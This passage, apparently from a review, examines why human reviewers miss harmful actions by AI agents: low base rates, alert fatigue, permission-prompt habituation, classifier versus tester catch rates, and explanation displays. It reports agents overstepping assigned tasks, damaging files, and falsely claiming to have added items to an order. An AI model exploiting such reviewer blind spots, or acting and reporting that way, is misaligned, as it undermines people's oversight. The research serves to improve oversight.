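The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how Yan's participants weighed the two kinds of error. Their catch rate and false rejection rate, at a base rate of 39%, suggest that they minded blocking a useful action about twice as much as letting a harmful one through. At a base rate of 2%, reviewers with the same priorities and the same d′ would do best by catching only about 5% of harmful actions. This calculation treats the 34 participants as one reviewer and uses the study's definition of a harmful action.

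### Searches for rare targets

When problems are rare, people become stricter about what counts as one, so they miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search crowded pictures for a target. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) reports that the searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

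*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a target rate of around 50% with one between 1% and 30%, mostly 2% to 5%. On average, the decision threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was larger when the two target rates were further apart, and about as large in professionals as in novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because the small studies found the biggest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because usable data were not available for them.

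The best test in a real workplace comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms with known answers, 50 of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 test mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

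| | In the clinic (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. All six radiologists in the laboratory session found seven of those 15. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. The error rates also imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter threshold may not fully explain the difference. With a d′ of 1.4 and a 1% base rate, a reader who maximised accuracy by weighing both errors equally would catch fewer than one cancer in 100. The radiologists in the clinic caught 70%, which is consistent with treating a missed cancer as about 80 times as bad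 as recalling a healthy patient.

A kind of problem can also be rare within a queue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in baggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise because players had hardly ever seen them. A reviewer who often sees agents delete the wrong file could similarly overlook the first one that copies a password to an outside server.

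### When the effect is weak or has another cause

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these misses were slips of the finger. They had 20 young adults search pictures of everyday objects for a tool. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
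|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When targets were rarest, people who could correct themselves took back well over half of their misses. Those who could not correct themselves slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them about it, which suggests that they often knew they had missed something. Participants usually answered in under three seconds. Fleck and Mitroff expected radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, to be free of this problem, but the screening study later found a large difference. A short delay before an approved action runs, with a button to take the approval back, would probably most help reviewers who click quickly.

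Results from face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, are mixed. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes work by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed nearly 50% of the mismatches when 10% of pairs were mismatched, compared with 25% when half were. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) lists two studies in which rarity made no significant difference to performance, though in one of them people still shifted their threshold. Feedback might explain part of the disagreement, since Papesh and colleagues later found an effect of rarity only when they told people after each answer whether it was right.

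Inattention is another serious explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often the minds of 60 people wandered as they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded, in the words of the paper's title, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Lapses can look partly like a stricter threshold for rejection. Suppose a reviewer who catches 84% of bad actions and falsely rejects 16% of good ones starts approving half of all cases without reading them. Both rates halve, as they could under a stricter threshold, but d′ also falls from 2 to 1.2. An organisation that sees a low catch rate should therefore work out d′ before deciding what is wrong. If d′ has not fallen, the reviewer is probably responding to the base rate or the costs. If it has, the reviewer may have stopped paying attention, or the cases may have become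 harder.

### Feedback and bursts of targets

Telling people after every decision whether they were right makes the low-prevalence effect worse. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the threshold shift was about one standard deviation larger with this feedback than with no feedback. Summaries after a block of decisions had no clear effect, but all the data on them came from a single publication.

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback can reverse the shift in people's judgements when a category becomes rare. People saw dots ranging from purple to blue and judged whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots were on the blue side, but only 10% of the next 400 were. As blue dots became rare, the same people became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue when they received feedback and more willing when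 they did not. In earlier experiments without feedback, people likewise became more willing to call proposed scientific experiments unethical as unethical proposals became rarer.

Lyu and colleagues argue that people keep track of different things depending on whether they get feedback. When targets are rare, most of a person's mistakes are false alarms, and someone who is told about each one tries to make fewer. Someone who gets no feedback notices only that they keep answering "no", and starts to say "yes" more often.

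Experienced reviewers of AI actions seem unlikely to become more suspicious as problems get rarer, even though they seldom learn how their decisions turned out, which might be expected to have that effect. Fleck and Mitroff gave participants no feedback but warned them that targets would be rare, and participants still missed 31% of the targets. A developer who has approved thousands of harmless commands knows just as well that problems are rare. Growing suspicion is more plausible when the rule is vague, for instance when a reviewer has to decide whether an agent has "exceeded its instructions".

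Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, whose remedies included forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only remedy that raised detection was inserting short bursts with many targets and feedback between long stretches with few targets and no feedback. It also increased false alarms, as expected from a lower threshold.

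The bursts also worked with airport screeners. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. They found more in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Seeded tests also raise the target rate, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting extra test cases did no better than having two people screen each case.

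Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that they reduced the effect, as the cost term in the rule would lead us to expect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) found that false feedback reduced it too. In earlier work on false feedback, researchers told people that some of their correct "nothing there" answers had been misses. This raises the catch rate by making people believe that targets are more common than they are, so an organisation that tried it on reviewers would be deliberately damaging their calibration.

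### How sure people are when they miss

A perfectly calibrated reviewer can still be very confident in most of their misses. If the earlier reviewer with a d′ of 2 and equal costs always states the correct probability, then when half the actions are harmful, they are about 69% sure that a typical harmful action they approve is safe. When 2% are harmful, they are about 91% sure, because the low base rate makes almost any approval likely to be correct.

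Confidence is still somewhat informative in the second queue, since the same reviewer is about 99.7% sure of a typical correct approval, but the useful differences are all near the top of the scale. A rule that sends approvals below 80% confidence for a second opinion would cover only about five of the 17 misses in 1,000 actions. A cut-off of 98% would cover 13 of them but require rechecking 167 approvals. An organisation should therefore consider the base rate when setting the cut-off.

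Real people don't adjust their confidence this well. In *The effect of the proportion of mismatching trials and task orientation*, Stephens, Semmler and Sauer (2017) varied the share of mismatched pairs in two face-matching experiments. Across all decisions, confidence could correspond closely to accuracy, and the share of mismatches made only a small difference. But when the researchers looked at "match" and "mismatch" decisions separately, changing the share greatly weakened the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

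For example, suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2 learns the job in a queue where half the actions are harmful, then moves to one where 2% are harmful but keeps the same midpoint threshold and the same average confidence of 84%.

| | Share right at a 50% base rate | Share right at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 84% | 84% |
| Approvals | 84% | 99.6% |
| Rejections | 84% | 10% |

The overall gap between confidence and accuracy is zero in both queues. The whole calibration curve also stays on the diagonal, because the curves are symmetrical and the growing underconfidence on approvals exactly offsets the growing overconfidence on rejections. A single calibration figure for all decisions would therefore not show that, in the second queue, the reviewer is on average about 72% sure of rejections, although nine in ten of them are wrong.

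A little evidence points the other way. An honours thesis, *The Impact of Exposure Duration and Target Prevalence on the Confidence-Accuracy Relationship*, found that rarity did not affect how well confidence tracked accuracy in face matching. It too found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on mismatched pairs, and it recommended using more of these pairs in future work, so its null result is weak evidence.

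The base rate can also change reviewers' confidence ratings without changing their ability to detect problems. Evans and colleagues cite work by Gur and colleagues in which the share of abnormal cases did not affect how well radiologists distinguished them from normal ones, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. A reanalysis found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had still shifted. Adjusting seeded-test scores for the base rate may therefore not be enough.

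### A better AI leaves harder errors

So far d′ has stayed fixed while the base rate changed. When an AI system improves, both may fall, because the errors that remain can also be the hardest for people to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with face recognition. An algorithm gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a set level. Raising that level produces fewer false matches, but those that remain have higher similarity scores.

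The researchers used four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. For each algorithm, they picked nine pairs of different people that it would wrongly match, three at each of three levels of strictness. At the loosest level, the algorithm wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. At the strictest, it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million. They added three pairs that showed the same person. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person".

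Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest level and 21% of those from the strictest. Their d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24. They also chose "absolutely certain these are different people" less often for the strictest level, so they had some sense that these pairs were harder. They accepted only 67% of the genuine matches.

Edakoth and colleagues also report that people used a less cautious threshold on the hardest pairs, but this interpretation is doubtful. The volunteers saw the pairs in random order and did not know which level each came from, so they could hardly have adjusted their threshold to the difficulty. The calculation also uses the same three genuine matches at every level, so the calculated threshold must fall whenever people accept more false matches, as they would if they applied a single threshold to more similar faces.

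Stricter settings still reduced the total number of errors. Out of a million pairs of strangers, about 900 would fall in the loosest band and nine in the strictest. If reviewers accepted 8.5% of the pairs in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest, they would accept about 77 and two false matches, respectively. Reviewers catch a smaller share of a better algorithm's errors, but it makes far fewer of them.

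Algorithms that were about equally accurate made errors that were not equally hard for reviewers to catch. At the strictest level, reviewers' d′ ranged from 1.06 with one algorithm to 1.44 with another, and their rate of wrong acceptance varied nearly twofold. An organisation that relies on human review might therefore get better results from one system than from another that is equally accurate. But each of these figures depends on only three false matches, so a few unusual lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

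Several differences from real review probably improved the volunteers' results. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged the volunteers to answer "different", whereas most matches that reach a border officer are genuine. The volunteers also didn't see the algorithm's output, while a real reviewer usually knows that it reported a match. The photographs were all of high quality. On the other hand, the researchers chose the most similar pairs at each level, and trained examiners would probably do better.

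d′ may not fall by the same amount for reviewers of AI agents, but even a modest fall matters when harmful actions are rare. If 2% of actions are harmful and a miss is as bad as a false rejection, the most accurate threshold for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.81 catches 11% of the harmful actions. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.24, it catches 0.6%, which means approving almost everything. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false rejection, the reviewer with a d′ of 1.24 should catch 73% of the harmful actions, at which point they also reject 27% of the acceptable ones.

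## How repeated alerts change the decision

A reviewer may treat the five-hundredth flagged action differently from the first, even if their skill and the base rate haven't changed. Researchers use "alert fatigue" for at least three processes that can cause this.

*Habituation* is a response that weakens because the same thing keeps happening. Someone who has clicked through a dialog box 300 times starts to click before reading it. *Overload* occurs when more alerts arrive than a person has the time or attention to sort. *Learned distrust* develops when a person finds that most alerts of some kind are irrelevant and so acts on fewer of them. The three make different predictions:

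| | What makes people respond less | What should restore the response | Effect on d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Seeing the same alert again, even if it is often right | A new appearance or a long break | Falls |
| Overload | More alerts, or harder cases, at one time | A quieter day | Falls |
| Learned distrust | A high share of irrelevant alerts | A run of alerts that prove right | None, if the person still reads them |

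Learning to distrust alerts can be good judgement, because when harmful actions are rare, it makes sense to require stronger evidence before rejecting one. A reviewer who has learned the true share of harmful actions can also be well calibrated, but Reviewer A showed that a reviewer can be well calibrated while approving everything.

### Override rates and what they leave out

Doctors override most drug alerts, though the rate varies widely. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with average override rates between 46% and 96%. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy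 alerts in one year (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

These rates do not show how often doctors were wrong. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, assessors judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. If doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts, anywhere from none to about 640 of those overrides could be inappropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

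Assessors in these studies agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. They had written criteria, and they judged both the patient's chart and the doctor's stated reason for the override. The stated reason may not mean much, however. Doctors at the Alabama hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often see an alert coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

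An override can have causes other than fatigue. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists duplicate messages, known exceptions, bad timing and justified clinical decisions.

The measured override rate also depends on what counts as an override. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) used the order log of an emergency department in Seoul and found that doctors overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts. In a later study of the same department, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reported 93%. Part of the difference arises because Park and colleagues counted it as an override when a doctor deleted an order after an alert and re-entered the same order within 48 hours. The log showed 182 orders in their sample as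 changed, but at least 155 of these were overrides. Counts of rejected agent commands would have the same problem if a developer rejected a command and approved the same one a minute later.

### Relevant alerts among hundreds of irrelevant ones

Park and colleagues' study is unusually useful because it assessed the alerts as well as the doctors' responses. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts, most of them about doses. They judged whether each alert suited the patient's condition and whether the prescribing doctor had responded appropriately, and settled disagreements by discussion.

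| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant alert (28)** | 13 (doctor changed the order) | 15 (doctor overrode the alert) | 0 |
| **Irrelevant alert (354)** | 340 (doctor overrode the alert) | 8 (doctor changed the order) | 6 |

The doctors responded appropriately in 353 of 382 cases, or 92.4%. If overriding an irrelevant alert is always appropriate, doctors who overrode every alert would have been right 354 times. The 92.4% therefore reflects how few of the alerts were relevant. The equivalent of a catch rate is 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, or 46%.

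The doctors still paid some attention to the alerts' content. They made a lasting change to the order after 46% of the relevant alerts but only about 2% of the irrelevant ones. This difference barely shows in the order log, where 7.0% of the alerts recorded as overridden were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those recorded as heeded.

The way the researchers chose the alerts affects both main results. They picked 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, expecting these to be less relevant, and left out drug interactions. Of the sampled alerts, 7.3% were relevant, and the share among all the hospital's alerts may well be higher.

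The sampling probably makes the doctors seem more responsive to alerts than they were, though. The researchers took nearly half of their cases from alerts logged as heeded, and these were scarce for some drugs. One antibiotic alert appeared 301 times but supplied only two such cases. If heeded alerts were also scarce for the other drugs, doctors in ordinary work would have acted on fewer than 46% of relevant alerts.

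The assessors' judgements are uncertain too. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and only 0.28 on whether the response was appropriate. The software did not record why a doctor overrode an alert, so the assessors had to work this out from the chart. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all cases belong in one category, as they did here. Even if every judgement was right, there were only 28 relevant alerts, so the true share heeded in cases like these could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%.

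Nobody asked the doctors how sure they were, so the study cannot show whether they were well calibrated.

### Habit, overload or distrust in clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared overload and habituation as explanations for alert fatigue. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The software had issued about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

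Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance was also 10% less likely with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference.

If habituation were the cause, a new reminder should work best at first and then lose its effect. Only one of the six new reminders the researchers could track showed this pattern. It was a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

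Ancker and colleagues conclude that their results support overload, and they count repeated alerts as a form of overload because repeats carry little information. But the result for repeats fits learned distrust at least as well. They themselves mention *probability matching*, in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding has proved useful.

Ignoring reminders may also cause more repeats, if an ignored reminder returns at the next visit. The study compared clinicians' averages, so it cannot show that an individual clinician accepts fewer reminders on days with more of them. Its test of habituation was also small, with only six reminders. An earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite did find that response rates to an alert about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

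Removing irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate without making anyone more attentive. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a hospital withdrew irrelevant alerts and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Suppose pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital withdraws 500 that they always override. If they treat the remaining 500 as before, they will override 430 of them, which is 86%.

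*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence of automatic responses. The researchers tracked one new alert that asked doctors at a Singapore hospital whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors dismissed the alert 91% of the 66,049 times it appeared. They dismissed about 13% within one second, which is hardly long enough to read it, and their average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 at the sixtieth.

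Wang and colleagues also calculated the strength of each doctor's habit after every alert:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + α × (aₜ − Hₜ)

Here H is habit strength, which starts at 0, and α sets how fast the habit forms. The variable aₜ is 1 if the doctor dismissed alert t and 0 if they acted on it. When α is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise H from 0 to 0.65, and acting on the next alert lowers it to 0.59. When a doctor's habit strength was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α.

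The formula is a running average of past dismissals, so it rises whether or not those dismissals were justified. A dismissed alert came back whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, and a doctor saw it about eight times per patient on average. A doctor who decided on Monday that the catheter had to stay had little reason to read the alert again on Tuesday. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the number of alerts a doctor had received about the same patient, and their data are good evidence that doctors stop reading. They did not assess which catheters should have come out, so the data are weak evidence that not reading the alerts led to wrong decisions.

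The allergy alerts in Alabama can be used to test whether doctors override selectively. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Doctors accepted 1.0% of alerts about drugs the patient had received before and 1.2% of the rest. Earlier safe use is a good reason to override, but if doctors were relying on it, they should have accepted the other alerts far more often. They accepted only 1.5% of alerts that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction.

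This near-uniform response suggests that the alert's content hardly mattered. Either habituation or distrust of the whole alert system would produce that pattern. Masud and colleagues argue for suppressing many alerts because patients had already tolerated a high share of the drugs, but they acknowledge that automatic overriding could also explain the override rate.

Doctors in Yoo and colleagues' data responded to context, overriding 57% of alerts about the most severely ill patients and 69% of alerts about the least ill. Senior doctors overrode fewer alerts than residents did (56% compared with 64%), although they would have overridden more if overrides simply increased with years of exposure.

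*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings that a patient's genes may affect how they respond to common painkillers. Each additional alert made an override more likely, and prescribers were more likely to accept an alert when over 409 days had passed since the last prescription. The second finding fits habituation, which fades after a long break, but it could also arise because prescribers have less reason to assume that a patient tolerates a drug last taken more than a year ago.

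People who receive the alerts describe all three processes. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some failed to notice alerts, some clicked through them automatically, and others found them too much effort to interpret. One doctor remembered reading an alert the first time and afterwards relying on knowing that "this is not relevant to me". Some broke the habit after making an error, then slipped back when nothing had gone wrong for a while. Some also said that an alert they dismissed quickly could still be useful because it prompted a moment's thought, so a doctor who overrides an alert quickly may still have considered it.

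The processes probably feed one another, since people who expect an alert to be irrelevant have little reason to keep reading it.

### Long runs of permission prompts

People who review agents' code also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed several. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

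The paper attributes the change to habituation, but reviewers would also approve more and comment less if they had learned that an agent's code was usually sound. The study did not establish whether the later approvals were mistakes. As evidence that the work had not become easier, the paper cites the median pull request staying the same size, but code can improve without getting shorter.

Many users deal with repeated prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. About 62% had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed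 to 80 of them, and prompts that did not make a command's effect clear contributed to 31. These are all reports of damage, so they cannot show how risky it is to turn prompts off. They do suggest that counting only the prompts people answer misses much of the effect of repeated prompts.

Anthropic's seeded test with 1,053 paid testers is the most direct evidence on long runs of prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the program replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

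Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its catch rate did not fall in longer sessions. The company also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected six that it allowed. The remaining counts follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

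The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed. Adding the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. The developer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's article, accepted that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

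It is less clear why the testers' catch rate fell. A fall in d′ would point to habituation and a stable d′ to learned distrust, but calculating it requires the rate at which testers rejected harmless commands, which Anthropic does not report. Suppose the false rejection rate early in a session was 3%, the rate at which ordinary Claude Code users reject prompts:

| | Early in the session | After 50 or more prompts |
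|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 17% | 5% |
| d′ if the false rejection rate stays at 3% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| d′ if the false rejection rate falls to 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If testers still rejected 3% of harmless commands, they had almost lost the ability to tell harmless commands from harmful ones. If that rate had fallen to 0.5%, they could tell them apart as well as before but now needed more evidence to reject a command.

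Anthropic also does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, or how many testers saw it late. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly, so part of the decline may reflect differences between people. Nobody recorded the testers' confidence. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work.

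The company published the experiment in an article announcing that the classifier would become the default reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. The difference between 14% and 89% is too large for modest design flaws to reverse, but the size of the decline within a session is much less certain.

Anthropic suggests that the 97% approval rate for permission prompts is a sign of reflexive clicking, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The comparison shows that people do not approve everything an agent presents. But users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, even if they don't think it is dangerous, and far more than 3% of plans may need changes. Plans may also appear less often than prompts. The difference is therefore consistent with habituation, with learned distrust, and with a sensible response to the base rate.

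*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that did measure confidence and false rejections. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with only a short description of the action. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) and rejected 10 of 120 acceptable ones (8%), which gives a d′ of about 1.3.

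The reviewers' confidence was almost no help in finding their errors. They were right 68% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.210, only slightly better than the 0.216 they would have scored by saying they were "68% sure" every time.

The prompts left out what made many of the requests unsafe. For example, an agent might ask to send a report to an approved recipient after filling it with data the user had said not to send out. Twelve decisions are too few to cause much fatigue, and a low base rate of unsafe requests cannot explain the approvals, because half the requests were unsafe. People can therefore approve most of the harmful actions they see without being tired of prompts. An organisation that blames fatigue may cut the number of prompts when it should change what they contain.

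### Fewer prompts did not bring more scrutiny

If repetition is the problem, people should judge better when they see fewer prompts. Yan's experiment can be used to test this. The four outcomes at the start came from a group of 34 people who decided on all 18 of an assistant's actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Two other groups watched the same simulated day.

For 44 people, a model had already approved eight actions that fitted the tasks. They decided on only the remaining ten, which included all seven that went too far. Another 35 people first set their own rules for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act. They did this for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

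| | Prompt for every action | Model filters first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about overreaching actions | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Approved when prompted | 96 (40.3%) | 142 (46.1%) | 133 (66.8%) |
| Share of all overreaching actions that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The model's filter raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%. Reviewers in the filtered group still approved overreach six points more often than those who saw every action, although noticing the higher share should have made them more willing to reject. The difference could easily be chance. People also finished the study in about 11 minutes, so even 18 prompts may not have tired them. The result is evidence against assuming that a shorter queue makes people more careful, but it cannot show what would happen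 if a developer went from 300 prompts a day to 30.

The 66.8% must be interpreted more carefully, because each person's rules determined which prompts that person saw. Someone who wrote "never" for private information got no prompt about reading private messages, though they might well have refused one. The remaining prompts went to people who had chosen to decide case by case and may have been more willing to approve. Yan therefore treats this as a conditional comparison, which cannot show that writing rules made people approve more.

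But this kind of selection cannot explain the whole difference. The rules automatically blocked 31 of the group's 245 overreaching actions and let 15 run. Even if all 46 are counted as refusals, the group's approval rate is 54% (133 of 245), still higher than in either of the other groups.

Comparing all the overreaching actions, whether or not they led to a prompt, avoids the selection. After adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of them than the group that decided on everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference from the filtered group was 14.5 points but was not reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had recruited extra people for the rules group alone, which weakens the randomisation. Among the people recruited before that, the gap between the rules group and the group that decided on everything was 25 points,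 though only 16 of them had written rules.

One of the seven actions, calling the airport to confirm a flight, raises the approval rate in every group. At least 84% of the people in each group who saw this prompt approved it, and many users would probably be glad of such a call. The pattern remains when this action is excluded. People approved 32% of the other overreach prompts in the group that decided on everything, 40% in the filtered group and 61% in the group with its own rules.

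The rules offered little protection mainly because people used them to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. Some of those approvals contradicted what the same people had said shortly before, when they answered questions about similar actions ahead of the task. People who had answered "never" approved the matching action in 24 of the 56 cases where they were later prompted about it. The experiment cannot show why, but people may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, or the action may have seemed more reasonable in context.

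Participants in all three groups reported high control. They also rated how often they were unsure whether they had made the right choice, which is the study's closest measure of confidence. The group with its own rules let far more overreach through than the other two groups, but neither of its ratings differed reliably from theirs. Asking reviewers how the process felt would therefore not have alerted an organisation to the problem. Each person gave only one rating for the whole session, so the study cannot show whether people were less sure of the approvals that turned out to be wrong.

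The evidence so far that there is a best number of prompts comes from simulation. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 actions for review lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% if an automatic guard sends only 64% of the actions. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people.

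The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Even if their alertness had never dropped, the testers would have approved about five in six dangerous commands.

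## How explanations change accuracy and confidence

In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers approved more than half of an agent's unsafe requests, but the prompts often left out what made the requests unsafe. Showing reviewers more information could help, but it can also make them more confident whether or not it exposes a mistake.

### What a reviewer can be shown

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to try Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one, and only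 three of those participants noticed.

A screen could present the agent's work on this task in at least six ways:

| What the reviewer sees | Error it could expose | How it could reassure without exposing an error |
|---|---|---|
| Full log of actions | The step where the agent estimated the price | The log is too long to read, and its length looks like thoroughness |
| Summary of the steps | A wrong method, such as counting three visits | The method is sensible, and the summary omits the estimate |
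| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | A forgotten child, or an assumption about where the family lives | A tick may only repeat the agent's own claim |
| Written rationale | A gap in the argument | A fluent argument can start from a wrong price |
| The AI's confidence score | None directly, though a low score is a reason to look harder | The reviewer adopts a high score as their own confidence |
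| Evidence for and against | A price page that contradicts the answer | The agent chose the pages, and the mere presence of sources is reassuring |

Even a full log is partly the agent's own account. In another task, a participant's log included the agent's claim that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the claim, but the browser showed only two items.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. Each person judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's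 process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

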